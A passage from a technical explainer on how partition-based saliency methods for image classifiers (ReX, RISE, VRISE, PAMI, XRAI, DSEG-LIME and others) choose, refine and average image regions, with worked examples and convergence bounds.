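ReX limits this work by pruning, which means dropping some passing images from the refinement queue. By default, it keeps only the passing image with the smallest visible area. According to ReX's *responsibility* module, pruning is a way to improve efficiency and possibly the quality of the result. Users can keep more of the images, or all of them, but this may slow ReX considerably. Another setting gives priority to small areas that recur in many passing images.

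In the bus photograph, the default can hide one of the two explanations. Suppose one region contains the whole rear tyre and another contains the front tyre. The rear tyre is sufficient alone, so its region passes and scores 1. The front tyre is sufficient only with a sliver of the rear one. Because that sliver lies in a region that already suffices, the two regions together are not a minimal sufficient set, and the region with the front tyre scores 0. If a boundary had cut off a sliver of the rear tyre, the front tyre and the sliver could have passed as a separate combination, but ReX would still have refined only the smaller of the two passing images.

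Ordering by area also differs from ordering by responsibility. A large region that keeps the label by itself scores 1, while two small regions that keep it only together score 1/2 each. If the two small regions cover less of the image, ReX refines them and not the large one. So the random sizes of the rectangles can determine which evidence the search examines more closely.

Pruning keeps the number of queries low. In a tutorial, ReX explains ResNet50's label for a photograph of a ladybird. The run uses 10 starting partitions and default settings except for the random seed and processor. The printed statistics list 343 passing and 763 failing masked images, or about 111 per starting partition. The total of 1,106 is consistent with 79 four-way splits at 14 masked images each, or about eight splits per starting partition. The average region had 373 pixels, the area of a square about 19 pixels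 wide.

The worst case takes far more queries. Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to $2^s nN$, where $s$ is the number of regions in each split, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting partitions. For one starting partition with four regions and a 224 by 224 image, $2^s n$ is about 803,000. Their proof bounds the number of steps by the number of pixels, which is reasonable if ReX splits each region once. Without pruning, ReX can refine a region more than once because the region can belong to several passing combinations, so the bound may be too low.

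### When the splitting stops

A branch of the search ends when a region would become smaller than the minimum size, which is 10 pixels in the current software, or when all four regions have the same score. If every split were even, each round would divide the region size by four. A 224 by 224 image would then have regions of about 12 pixels after six rounds, and a seventh round would go below the minimum. The ladybird run reached a maximum depth of 7, close to what even splits would allow.

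The 2021 version stopped much earlier, ending a branch when a region's height or width fell below a tenth of the image's. For a 224 by 224 image, that is about 22 pixels, and a square of that width has about 500 pixels. In Chockler and colleagues' bus example, which used a network designed for partly hidden objects, refinement went only two levels deep. The resulting map highlighted the front of the bus but was coarse overall. The 2026 paper uses ResNet50 for its bus example and also describes the map from a single partition as crude, although the map marks the relevant areas.

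Equal scores end a branch because they give no reason to prefer one region over another. This includes the case where all four scores are 0 because no combination of the smaller regions keeps the label. By default, ReX also limits the search to a depth of 10 levels, though the search can go slightly deeper because ReX checks the limit only at the end of a round. Users can also cap the number of combinations, but there is no cap by default.

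Stopping a branch when all its regions score equally saves queries, but it can end the search too early. If each of the four regions contains enough evidence to keep the label on its own, all four score 1 and the branch ends, even though each region would have been easy to refine by itself. This could happen with the starfish photograph, which has four separate sufficient pixel sets, if the first split put one set in each region.

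### An object in the centre

An object in the exact centre, as in the earlier four-quadrant example, is the simplest case in which a single partition fails. The quadrants score alike under either definition, so ReX stops after the first round. If they are also equal in size, every pixel gets the same score, so the ranking contains no information about the object.

The same thing happens even when the object isn't exactly in the centre, as long as each of the four regions contains a part that the label requires. This is more likely when the object is large. Splitting each quadrant further while the other three are visible might have helped, because ReX could have found the corner that contains part of the object, but the rule about equal scores prevents further splitting.

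When the four regions differ in size, the result can be misleading as well as uninformative, because a patch of background in the smallest region then ranks above part of the object in the largest.

ReX then tries another starting partition, but the pseudocode of Chockler and colleagues doesn't discard the failed attempt. It returns the equal scores, which enter the map with the scores from other starts. A uniform map doesn't harm the ranking, but a map based on unequal rectangles adds some noise. A new partition helps if it moves the boundaries so that fewer regions contain a necessary part of the object. The regions then get different scores, and refinement can continue.

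### The assumption behind refinement

Refinement saves work by not splitting regions with low scores. This is safe only if the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the regions with the highest responsibility, and Chockler and colleagues say the method's scalability depends on this observation. They add that it can fail when important pixels lie among pixels of very low responsibility, especially in adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier. They report no such failures in practice, which the 2021 paper attributes to the continuous nature of images and the 2026 paper to strong correlations in the data.

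The assumption is plausible for a compact object such as a tyre. A region that contains the tyre also contains most of the surrounding pixels that matter, so a high score is a good guide to where to search next.

The most responsible pixels can lie outside the most responsible region, even when the image has not been attacked. Suppose two patches of 50 pixels each, in different regions, are together enough to keep the label, and so is a block of 1,000 pixels in a third region. Suppose also that both sets are minimal. Each pixel in the patches then has a responsibility of 1/100, and each pixel in the block has 1/1,000. But the third region has a responsibility of 1, while the other two have 1/2 each. If the third region is also smaller than the other two combined, ReX refines the third region and never refines the two patches from that starting partition.

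A region can also lose the label because of other pixels it contains. A small patch may be sufficient when everything around it is masked, but the surrounding pixels may favour another class strongly enough to change the label when they are visible. If every combination that shows the whole region fails, the region scores 0 and ReX doesn't split it. ReX then misses the patch, although a smaller rectangle around it would have passed.

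Chockler and colleagues have not encountered such cases, but this is limited evidence because the search makes them hard to find. ReX does not examine the interior of a region it discards. An exact calculation for every pixel would reveal the mistake, but it is infeasible. A different starting partition can separate the patch from its surroundings or put two scattered patches into one region, which gives the search another chance to find them.

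## Where the partitions come from

Repeating the search from a new partition can help only if the boundaries differ from the earlier ones. ReX and RISE place the boundaries at random, without using the image. Other methods compute them from the image's colours and edges, and vary them by changing the segmentation algorithm's settings. One can also argue for skipping the averaging and putting the effort into a single partition that follows the objects in the image.

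### Random rectangles

By default, ReX draws the positions of its rectangles from a uniform distribution and repeats the whole search 20 times. It offers other distributions, but its *Configuration* page describes them as experimental and recommends only the uniform one.

The simplest way to get four rectangles is to make one vertical and one horizontal cut across the image. If both positions are drawn uniformly at random, the chance of cutting through an object depends on the object's size but not on its location. If an object takes up 30% of the width and 30% of the height, both cuts miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If it is twice as wide and twice as high, they both miss it only 16% of the time. Choosing positions near the middle more often would give rectangles of more similar size, but it would also cut centred objects more often, and the subject of a photograph is usually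 near the centre.

Uniform cuts still treat the centre and the border differently. On average, the part containing a central pixel spans three quarters of the image's width, compared with half for a pixel at the border. ReX divides a region's responsibility by its number of pixels, so the same responsibility tends to give a central pixel a lower score. Refinement should reduce this imbalance because a pixel's position within the later rectangles is random.

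Rectangles suit compact evidence such as a tyre or a face. They are less suited to a rope that runs diagonally across the picture, because any rectangle that contains the whole rope also contains a lot of background. ReX can only approximate the rope with many small rectangles, which it finds only if the search reaches rectangles that small.

### Shifted grids

RISE is older than ReX and simpler. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask in three steps:

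1. **Draw a coarse grid.** Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is visible with probability 1/2.
2. **Enlarge it.** Interpolation stretches the grid to 256 by 256 pixels and blends the values of neighbouring cells. Each cell is now 32 pixels wide.
3. **Shift it.** RISE cuts a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of the enlarged grid at a random position, which moves the cell boundaries by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

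The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks from $2^{50,176}$ to $2^{49}$ for each shift. The blending avoids sharp edges in the masked image and makes the final map smooth. It also darkens many pixels instead of removing them, so the cells are not strictly regions.

Petsiuk and colleagues say little about the shift except that it makes the masking more flexible. When Sakowicz (2022) ran RISE without the shift in a master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, the grid lines remained visible in the final map even when the masks were blurred.

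ReX keeps one starting partition for an entire search, then draws a new one for the next search. RISE moves its grid for every masked image, so its average over thousands of masks is also an average over grid positions, and it doesn't produce a separate map for each position. This works because RISE scores pixels directly, whereas each of LIME's coefficients belongs to a region that has to stay the same across masked images.

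The shift moves the cells but doesn't change their size. Large cells give coarse maps, while masks with small cells rarely show a whole feature. If each cell has a 50% chance of being visible, a feature that covers four cells is fully visible in one mask out of 16 on average, and a feature that covers 16 cells in one out of 65,536. In Sakowicz's experiments, maps from grids with fewer than six cells per side settled quickly but lacked detail, and maps from grids with more than 12 were noisy unless RISE used over 10,000 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues also found noisy maps, especially when the objects in a picture differed in size.

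### Random polygons

Sakowicz's method, VRISE, replaces the squares with the cells of a Voronoi mesh. A program scatters points over the image at random and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which produces polygons of varying size and shape. Sakowicz expected these cells to trace important areas more closely than large squares do.

VRISE generates many meshes and takes the same number of masks from each. It never combines cells from different meshes in one mask, because the cells would overlap. It then blurs the masks and averages them much as RISE does. In the largest test, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each map used 1,000 meshes of 49 cells each. With ResNet50 this meant eight masks per mesh, far too few to score 49 cells separately, but the map needs only the average over all the meshes.

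A photograph of several goldfish shows how misleading a single mesh can be. Sakowicz first built a mesh by hand in which every fish had its own cell. He then added a point so that a boundary ran through the highest-scoring fish. Its score dropped, and the second-ranked fish moved into first place. When he added another point to split that fish, the top score moved back to a piece of the original one. The classifier and the photograph stayed the same, and each map used 1,000 masks, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes.

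Maps from one random mesh were also very inconsistent from run to run. With 100 or more meshes, even the least similar maps made with the same settings had an average similarity of about 0.95 out of 1, and VRISE was about as consistent as RISE. Moving the boundaries thus seems to matter more than their shape. On the ImageNet photographs, the polygons modestly improved insertion and deletion scores, but the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box slightly less often. The advantage over squares was clearest when the cells were few and large and the picture contained several objects.

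Voronoi cells are independent of the image only if the points are scattered without using it. Sakowicz mentions an earlier method for finding prominent objects that places the points according to local contrast, which turns the mesh into a kind of segmentation.

### Averaging segmentations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, average over segmentations instead. They argue that any single algorithm will put parts of the object and parts of the background into the same region, and the background then shares the object's high score. Their method has four steps:

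1. **Segment the image 20 times.** Felzenszwalb's algorithm runs with six settings, SLIC with eight, and two others, SEEDS and watershed, with three each.
2. **Show one region at a time.** PAMI blurs the rest of the image, and the probability of the original label becomes the region's score.
3. **Average.** Every pixel gets the score of its region in each segmentation, and PAMI takes the mean of the 20 maps.
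4. **Repeat.** In a second run, the algorithms segment the averaged map instead of the photograph.

PAMI's partitions vary because of the choice of algorithm and settings, not because of chance. The settings mainly change the size of the regions. SLIC's target number of regions, for example, ranges from 10 to 80, so PAMI covers several scales where RISE has one. The mix is somewhat arbitrary. If all maps count equally, SLIC supplies 40% of the average because it has the most settings. The method also needs a fair number of queries, because each region takes one query per run and SLIC, SEEDS and watershed have a combined target total of 480 regions.

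Showing one region at a time favours parts that the classifier can recognise on their own. If the label requires both a handle and a blade, and they lie in different regions, neither gets much credit. A coarser segmentation may put them in the same region, which is a good reason to include several scales.

The second run is the most original part of PAMI. Its boundaries follow the classifier's responses, so they can separate an object from a background of similar colour, as long as the first map already shows some difference between the two. If every segmentation in the first run merged them, the averaged map has no edge between them. Shi and colleagues show photographs in which the second run gives a clearer border around the object. This is encouraging, but the clearer border may not be accurate, because segmenting a map also sharpens its mistakes.

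PAMI also has a version without segmentation, which slides a circular window of radius 40 pixels over the image in 6-pixel steps. A pixel's score is the mean output over all windows that contain it. The sliding window systematically covers the positions that RISE samples at random.

### Selecting among segments

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) also uses several segmentations to keep the result from depending on one group of settings, but it does not average over them. It is not a black-box method either, because it first computes a score for every pixel from the network's gradients and only then uses the regions.

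XRAI runs Felzenszwalb's algorithm at six scales and pools the segments that have at least 20 pixels. It widens each segment by 5 pixels, because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Starting from an empty selection, it repeatedly adds the segment with the largest gain in pixel scores per unit of area. It ranks the segments by the order in which it adds them.

In an average of 20 maps, a badly drawn region in one map has a weight of one twentieth. In XRAI, the same region may have no influence, or it may rank first. Selecting the highest value also favours segments whose scores are too high by chance. However, XRAI's segments only group existing scores and do not affect which images the network processes, so a boundary through an object does less damage than in LIME.

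| Method | What changes between partitions | Regions | How the results are combined | Evidence it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Positions of the cuts, at random | Rectangles, smaller where the label depends on them | Mean of the maps from all starts | Compact parts that fit into a rectangle |
| RISE | Position of the grid, at random for each mask | Squares of one size with soft edges | Mean of the masks, weighted by the output | Features about as large as a cell |
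| VRISE | Positions of the points, at random for each mesh | Polygons of varying size with soft edges | Mean of the masks, weighted by the output | Similar to RISE, over a wider range of sizes |
| PAMI | Algorithm and settings | Patches of similar colour at several scales | Mean of 20 maps | Parts with clear edges that are recognisable alone |
| XRAI | Scale setting of one algorithm | Overlapping patches of similar colour | Selection by pixel score per area | Patches where high pixel scores are concentrated |

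### Errors that segmentations share

Averaging removes errors that differ from map to map. Suppose that the placement of the boundaries adds an error with variance $\sigma^2$ to a pixel's score in each of $N$ maps, and that the errors in any two maps have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the mean is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and averaging 20 maps reduces the variance to 5% of its original value. If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging 20 maps reduces it only to 52.5%, which is about as good as averaging two independent maps. Adding more maps hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below 50%.

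Segmentations of the same photograph are likely to have correlated errors because the algorithms rely on the same cues. Felzenszwalb's algorithm, SLIC, SEEDS and watershed work differently, but all respond to differences in colour or brightness. If a brown dog lies on a brown sofa, all four may merge the dog's back with the sofa, and changing their settings does not add an edge that the picture lacks. A sharp shadow across the dog may also lead all four to split the dog in the same place. *LIMEcraft* lists other pictures that are hard to segment automatically, including partly covered objects, zebra stripes, and X-rays in which different organs have almost the same brightness.

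The six-pixel strip from the earlier example shows the extreme case. The classifier needs pixels 3 and 4, and suppose the strip's colour changes only after pixels 2 and 5. A segmentation algorithm may cut at either edge or at both:

| Cuts after pixel | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixels 3 and 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

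Pixel 5 has no influence on the label, yet it ties with pixels 3 and 4 in every row, and therefore in every average of the rows. A single cut at a random position has a one in five chance of falling after pixel 4, which separates pixel 5 from pixels 3 and 4. The average scores over all five cut positions are 0.213 each for pixels 3 and 4 and 0.163 for pixel 5.

Real segmentation algorithms do not agree this closely. In Shi and colleagues' example pictures, the four algorithms give visibly different maps, and the average looks cleaner than most of them. But Shi and colleagues did not measure how strongly the errors are correlated, so it is unclear how many independent maps their 20 segmentations are equivalent to. The number is probably well below 20, if only because many of the segmentations differ from each other in just one setting.

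Random partitions avoid this problem because each draw is independent of the image and of earlier draws. Image noise therefore cannot move their starting boundaries. But the same rule generates every draw. If it produces rectangles, and rectangles fit a diagonal rope poorly, that error appears in every draw and averaging does not remove it.

### The case for one good partition

The quality of each partition matters as well as independence. Most random boundaries cut through objects and mix them with background, so a map from one random partition can have a much larger error than a map from a good segmentation. If the error variance of the segmentation's map is a twentieth as large, that single map does as well as an average over 20 random partitions, with perhaps a twentieth of the computation. Pihlgren and Främling measured an advantage for SLIC over a fixed grid, which is consistent with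 this, although they did not test averages over many grids.

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) argue in *Beyond Pixels* that the segmentation algorithms LIME normally uses were not designed to tell objects apart, and that a large number of regions makes LIME unstable. Their version, DSEG-LIME, instead gets its regions from a large trained segmentation model, mainly Segment Anything.

Segment Anything returns overlapping segments, such as a person and their clothes. DSEG-LIME discards segments with fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the clothes below the person. It uses the top level of the tree as regions and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest segment. LIME then scores the regions as usual. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME adds the parts of the highest-scoring regions and runs LIME again. This resembles refinement in ReX, except that a car splits into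 doors and windshields instead of random rectangles. The main experiments use only the top level. Knab and colleagues report better results on several measures than with conventional segmentations.

In a 224 by 224 image, the 500-pixel limit would merge any region smaller than a square about 22 pixels wide into a neighbouring region. A small watermark or identification code could therefore disappear from the explanation, even if the classifier relied on it.

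An expert can also supply the regions. In LIMEcraft, the user outlines an object or uploads a finished mask, and the software divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the outline. The user chooses how many regions go on each side, so a skin lesion can be divided more finely than the skin around it. The outline also allows tests for which a random rectangle would be of little use. In one such test, *LIMEcraft* changed the colour of an outlined lesion, and the classifier's answer went from a common mole, at 55%, to a benign keratosis, at almost 100%.

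Segmentation software keeps improving. *H-SPAM* (2026) generates nested regions, so it can split 50 regions into 150, 500 or 1,250 without moving the existing boundaries. A method like ReX could use such a hierarchy instead of random splits. But better software will not determine which partition is correct. *SUPERVISE* (2026), a framework for comparing superpixel algorithms, treats the task as ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique solution, and describes the evaluation of these algorithms as poorly standardised.

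### When meaningful regions are worth more

Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their ears alone. If the whole dog is one region, LIME gives the whole dog a high score, and the neat outline comes from the segmentation, as it could with the malaria parasites. An average over random partitions would be blurrier but centred on the ears. Knab and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

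Random partitions are the better choice when nobody knows what the classifier uses, because regions that follow whole objects may hide its reliance on a texture, a patch of background or a small part of the object. They are also safer for images whose edges are misleading, such as noisy pictures or X-rays.

Meaningful regions are more useful when someone already has a specific question. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a lung classifier relies on a lesion that a radiologist has outlined. Hiding the whole lesion tests this directly, while random rectangles would always hide some healthy tissue too or leave part of the lesion visible. Meaningful regions also help when each query is slow or expensive, because a user may be able to test only a dozen regions.

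Comparing many images also requires regions that correspond from one image to the next. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, look for models that rely on a person's sex when they are supposed to recognise something else, such as a disease. Their method, OSCAR, ranks the regions in every image, takes each region's median rank over the whole test set, and compares the result with that of a second model trained to predict sex. For brain scans, OSCAR gets these regions by aligning each scan with an anatomical atlas of 95 regions. Achara and colleagues warn that a fixed atlas may introduce bias.

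The OSCAR paper tests two grids and two superpixel partitions on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. Coarse grids should suit cues spread over the image, and fine grids local ones, so the paper recommends reporting both. The choice of partition made little difference. OSCAR's main measure is the correlation between the two models' rankings after removing what a reference model, trained on balanced data, can explain. With ResNet50, this correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 for the faces and between 0.90 and 0.92 for the X-rays across the four partitions.

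This agreement does not mean that LIME or ReX would be equally insensitive to the partition. OSCAR divides up finished attribution maps, which in these experiments came from the network's internals, so its regions never determine what the classifier is shown. A method that uses random partitions can also apply its regions last, by first averaging over the partitions to score each pixel and then adding up the scores inside a lesion or an atlas region. The doctor still gets a number for the lesion, and the outline does not affect the masked images. However, some of the lesion's score will spill over its border, so hiding the lesion itself is still better when the lesion is very small.

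## Averaging the scores, and how many partitions it takes

Each starting partition puts the boundaries in different places, so its errors are different too. ReX adds up the maps from N starting partitions, and the errors partly cancel. The number of partitions needed depends mainly on how close the competing pixels' scores are.

### The averaging loop

The loop that Chockler and colleagues describe starts with a total of 0 for every pixel and repeats four steps N times:

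1. Draw a random partition of the image into four rectangles.
2. Score the rectangles, and refine the combinations that keep the label.
3. Divide the responsibility of each resulting region by its number of pixels.
4. Add that number to the total of every pixel in the region.

ReX then sorts the pixels by their totals. If $P_c(u)$ is the region that contains pixel $u$ at the end of round $c$, and $R_c$ gives the responsibilities in that round, the total is

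$$r_u=\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{R_c(P_c(u))}{|P_c(u)|}.$$

Chockler and colleagues call the result an average, but their printed algorithm never divides by N. Dividing every total by the same number wouldn't change the ranking. It matters only when comparing the values themselves, since a pixel's total after 100 partitions is about five times its total after 20. Totals also make runs easy to combine, because adding the maps from two runs of 20 partitions gives the map of one run of 40. ReX's *resp_maps* page lists a method for merging maps.

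The six-pixel strip shows how the totals build up. The classifier needs pixels 3 and 4, and suppose the first three cuts fall after pixels 2, 5 and 4:

| Partitions so far | Latest cut after pixel | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

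After two partitions, pixel 5 is still tied with pixels 3 and 4, and the third partition breaks the tie. Pixels 1 and 6 are equally irrelevant, but pixel 1 has a higher score because two of the three partitions happened to give the left side higher scores.

If all five cuts occur equally often, the mean scores of the six pixels are 0.123, 0.163, 0.213, 0.213, 0.163 and 0.123. Pixels 3 and 4 have the highest means because no other pixel scores higher than either of them under any cut, and the pixels that tie with them change from cut to cut.

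### Large and small regions

Dividing by area favours small regions, which is reasonable because a small region that keeps the label by itself locates the evidence more precisely than a large one. Suppose a region covering three quarters of the image keeps the label by itself, and so does a region of 12 pixels. Without the division, every pixel in both regions would get the same score. Achara and colleagues face a related problem when they rank regions of an anatomical atlas, and they suggest dividing by area if the regions vary widely in size, so that the large ones don't dominate the ranking.

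In the strip, the choice doesn't affect the order of the pixels. Copying each region's score to all its pixels gives means of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The choice matters much more in ReX, because one partition whose search reaches a tiny region can add more to a pixel's total than many partitions whose searches stopped early.

### How fast the average settles

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an average and the value it would approach with unlimited partitions. For independent draws, it equals the standard deviation of the scores from single partitions divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many partitions. Pixel 1 of the strip has a standard deviation of 0.104, so its standard error is 0.033 with 10 partitions, 0.023 with 20 and 0.012 with 80.

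Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) derive the same rate for a different kind of average in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They average maps over randomly altered copies of an image. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent draws from one distribution and fixed limits on the values. Random partitions also meet these conditions.

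A ranking depends on differences between scores. Suppose pixel A's score exceeds pixel B's by $D$ on average, and the two differ by at most $b$ in any one partition. The difference then lies between $-b$ and $b$, a range of $2b$. The average puts the pixels in the wrong order, or makes them tie, only if it falls at least $D$ below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

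$$\exp\left(-\frac{2ND^2}{(2b)^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{ND^2}{2b^2}\right).$$

To bring this limit down to 5%, N has to be about $6b^2/D^2$:

| Average difference $D$ | Partitions that guarantee at most 5% |
|---|---|
| $b/2$ | 24 |
| $b/5$ | 150 |
| $b/10$ | 600 |
| $b/100$ | 60,000 |

Pixels with nearly equal scores therefore take many partitions to order correctly. The number of pixels matters less, because the number of partitions needed grows only with its logarithm. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs. If the scores in every pair differed by at least $D$, ordering all the pairs correctly with 95% probability would take only about eight times as many partitions as ordering one pair. But real images contain many pixels with almost equal scores, so no practical N orders every pair correctly.

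The bound is often pessimistic, because it assumes the worst distribution of differences that the limits allow. Pixels 2 and 3 of the strip have an average difference of 0.05 and a largest difference of 0.25, so the bound requires 150 partitions. The two pixels tie under every cut except the one after pixel 2, which puts pixel 3 ahead. The order is therefore correct once that cut has been drawn, and 14 draws are enough for a 95% chance of that.

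In the same way, the cut after pixel 4 is the only one that separates pixels 4 and 5. Pixels 3 and 4 therefore lead alone once both of these cuts have occurred. Each draw misses a particular one of them with probability 0.8 and misses both with probability 0.6, so the probability of success after N draws is

$$1-2(0.8)^N+(0.6)^N.$$

| Partitions | Probability that pixels 3 and 4 lead alone |
|---|---|
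| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 50 | more than 99.9% |

The order of some pixels never settles, however many partitions ReX draws. Pixels 1 and 6, for example, have the same expected score, so chance decides which ranks higher. With more partitions, the difference between their average scores shrinks towards 0, but a ranking doesn't show how large the difference is.

### Rare high scores

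The strip is an easy case because no partition gives pixel 2 a higher score than pixel 3. ReX's maps can be much noisier, since most of a pixel's total may come from a few partitions in which the search ended in a tiny region around that pixel.

Suppose the search ends in a tiny region containing pixel A in 10% of partitions, and in an equally small region containing pixel B in another 5%. Both pixels get 0 in all other partitions, so A's expected score is twice B's. But after 20 partitions, the search has ended in a region containing A only twice on average, and in one containing B only once, so A is ahead in just 61% of runs. A is ahead in 95% of runs after about 180 partitions.

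Such errors matter less for the sufficient pixel set than for the full ranking. By default, ReX reveals pixels in groups of 10 when it builds the set, so swapping pixels within a group doesn't change the set. Neither does swapping two pixels that both end up in it. An error is more serious if it lifts a whole patch of background into the top few hundred pixels, because the set may then include the patch.

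### From 50 partitions to 20

In the 2021 preprint, Chockler and colleagues used 50 starting partitions and wrote that the result "quickly converges" as the number increases. The current default is 20. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, more partitions generally lead to smaller explanations. This is probably because a less noisy ranking puts fewer irrelevant pixels ahead of the ones needed for the label.

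The evidence for convergence in both papers is a series of heat maps of a bus. In the 2026 version, the map from one partition is crude, but maps from more partitions show two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person standing in front of the bus. By 100 partitions, the peak around the rear tyre is clearly higher, though the other is still visible. Chockler and colleagues extracted two different sufficient pixel sets from the map with 30 partitions, so the weaker peak was still usable then.

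The weaker peak's decline is probably due to chance in the earlier maps. Every partition comes from the same random rule, so adding more should not systematically lower one peak relative to another. The series is a useful illustration, but it covers only one photograph, and heat maps can look alike even when many pixels have changed rank. A picture with several peaks of similar height would need more partitions to rank them reliably.

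Using 50 partitions instead of 20 lowers the standard error by 37% and takes 2.5 times as much computation. Twenty may well be enough to show which part of the image matters, but even 50 may be too few to show which of two tyres matters more.

### What the partitions cost

For a 224 by 224 image with four regions per split and 10 starting partitions, the worst-case bound of $2^s nN$ is about 8 million queries. The ladybird run in ReX's tutorial had the same dimensions and used 1,106. That is thousands of times fewer, though the comparison is rough because the bound leaves out a constant factor.

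The bound correctly implies that the number of queries grows in proportion to N. At the ladybird run's rate of about 111 masked images per partition, 20 partitions would take about 2,200 queries, 50 would take 5,500 and 100 would take 11,000. Building the final set adds few queries. The ladybird's set has 140 pixels, or 0.28% of the image, so ReX needed only about 14 groups of 10 pixels to recover the label.

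The whole search took 127 seconds without a graphics processor. Each partition took about 10 to 17 seconds, because some starting partitions lead to longer searches than others. ReX's optional cap on the number of combinations applies to each starting partition separately, so with a cap of 1,000 and 20 partitions, the search could consider 20,000 combinations.

The starting partitions are independent, so several machines can share the work, as Chockler and colleagues pointed out in 2021. With one machine per partition, the search would take only as long as the slowest partition. Refinement within a partition is harder to divide among machines, because the region ReX splits next depends on the results for the current one.

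### Options that change the average

ReX has three settings that change what each partition adds to the map. All three are off by default.

The first weights responsibility by the classifier's confidence. If the weight is proportional to confidence, a masked image labeled "bus" with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one labeled "bus" with probability 0.1. This uses information that the label alone leaves out, but it requires a classifier that outputs its confidence.

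The second multiplies the responsibility of a passing image by its depth in the search. A pass in the seventh round then counts seven times as much as a pass in the first, on top of the advantage that small regions already have. This matters because the software apparently adds scores for passing images from every round, whereas the printed algorithm adds only those of the final regions. ReX's *Configuration* page recommends the setting for cleaner peaks but warns that it tends to lower weaker peaks, so it is a poor choice for finding several explanations of the same label.

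The third setting subtracts the responsibility calculated for failing images from the map. More than two thirds of the masked images in the ladybird run failed, so the default map leaves most of the results unused. According to the documentation, subtracting this responsibility can reduce noise, especially together with depth scaling. But a failing image shows only that something was missing, and its visible pixels may still be necessary. When the strip's cut falls between pixels 3 and 4, each region fails alone, so the setting subtracts from the scores of both pixels that matter.

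The strip also shows that greater contrast doesn't necessarily make a ranking more reliable. If each region that fails alone gets a penalty of 1, shared equally among its pixels, the average lead of pixel 3 over pixel 2 triples from 0.05 to 0.15. But the cut after pixel 2 is still the only one that separates them, so the chance of the correct order after N draws doesn't change.

### Means, medians and ranks

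Taking the median of each score is another way to combine maps. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) shows that the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the individual maps, while the median minimizes the total absolute distance. It also proves that an aggregate typically has a smaller error than the individual explanations have on average. The best individual map may still be better than the aggregate.

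A median is less sensitive than a mean to extreme values, which are common in ReX's uneven maps, but it can also be unaffected by what happens in a minority of the maps. In the strip, only one of the five cuts separates pixel 3 from pixel 2, and the median misses the difference: pixels 2, 3, 4 and 5 all have a median score of 0.2. The problem would be worse in ReX, where a pixel that gets 0 in most partitions has a median of 0 even if the search repeatedly ends in a tiny region around it.

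Another option is to rank the pixels separately for each partition and average the ranks. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) do this with the columns of data tables in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*. Their method, RAMP, trains models on many random subsets of the rows and columns, ranks the columns in each subset by importance, and averages each column's ranks. A second version, RAMPART, drops the lower-ranked half of the columns after each round and uses the remaining computation to rank the rest.

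Averaging ranks gives every partition the same influence. Suppose pixel A scores 1/12 in one partition and 0 in 19 others, while pixel B scores 1/500 in all 20. A has the higher total, 0.083 against 0.04, but B ranks ahead of A in 19 of the 20 partitions, so averaging ranks puts B first. This prevents a single lucky search from determining the order, but it also discards the information that the classifier recognised the object from about 12 pixels around A. Averaging scores seems more useful for finding small sufficient sets. Both methods give the same order in the strip.

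Chen and colleagues prove that RAMP finds the correct order of the top $k$ features with high probability, but their conditions don't suit images. The top features must not tie, but pixels in the same region always do. A more important feature must also rank above a less important one in more than half of the subsets that contain both. In the strip, pixel 3 ranks above pixel 2 after only one cut in five, yet the average still gives the correct order. The number of subsets required for their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features, divided by the subset size. Even if every subset contained all 50,176 pixels, this would be about 2.5 billion before the remaining factors.

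### Comparing two seeds

A simple way to check whether N is large enough is to run the method twice, changing only the random seed, and compare the maps. If they disagree about the important pixels, neither is reliable. Either way, the two maps can be added together, so the extra run isn't wasted.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes several measures for such comparisons. *Rank correlation*, also called Spearman correlation, compares the ranks of all features. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Feature agreement* counts how many features are among the top $k$ in both explanations. Dividing the count by $k$ gives the *top-k overlap*. A stricter version counts only features with the same rank in both.

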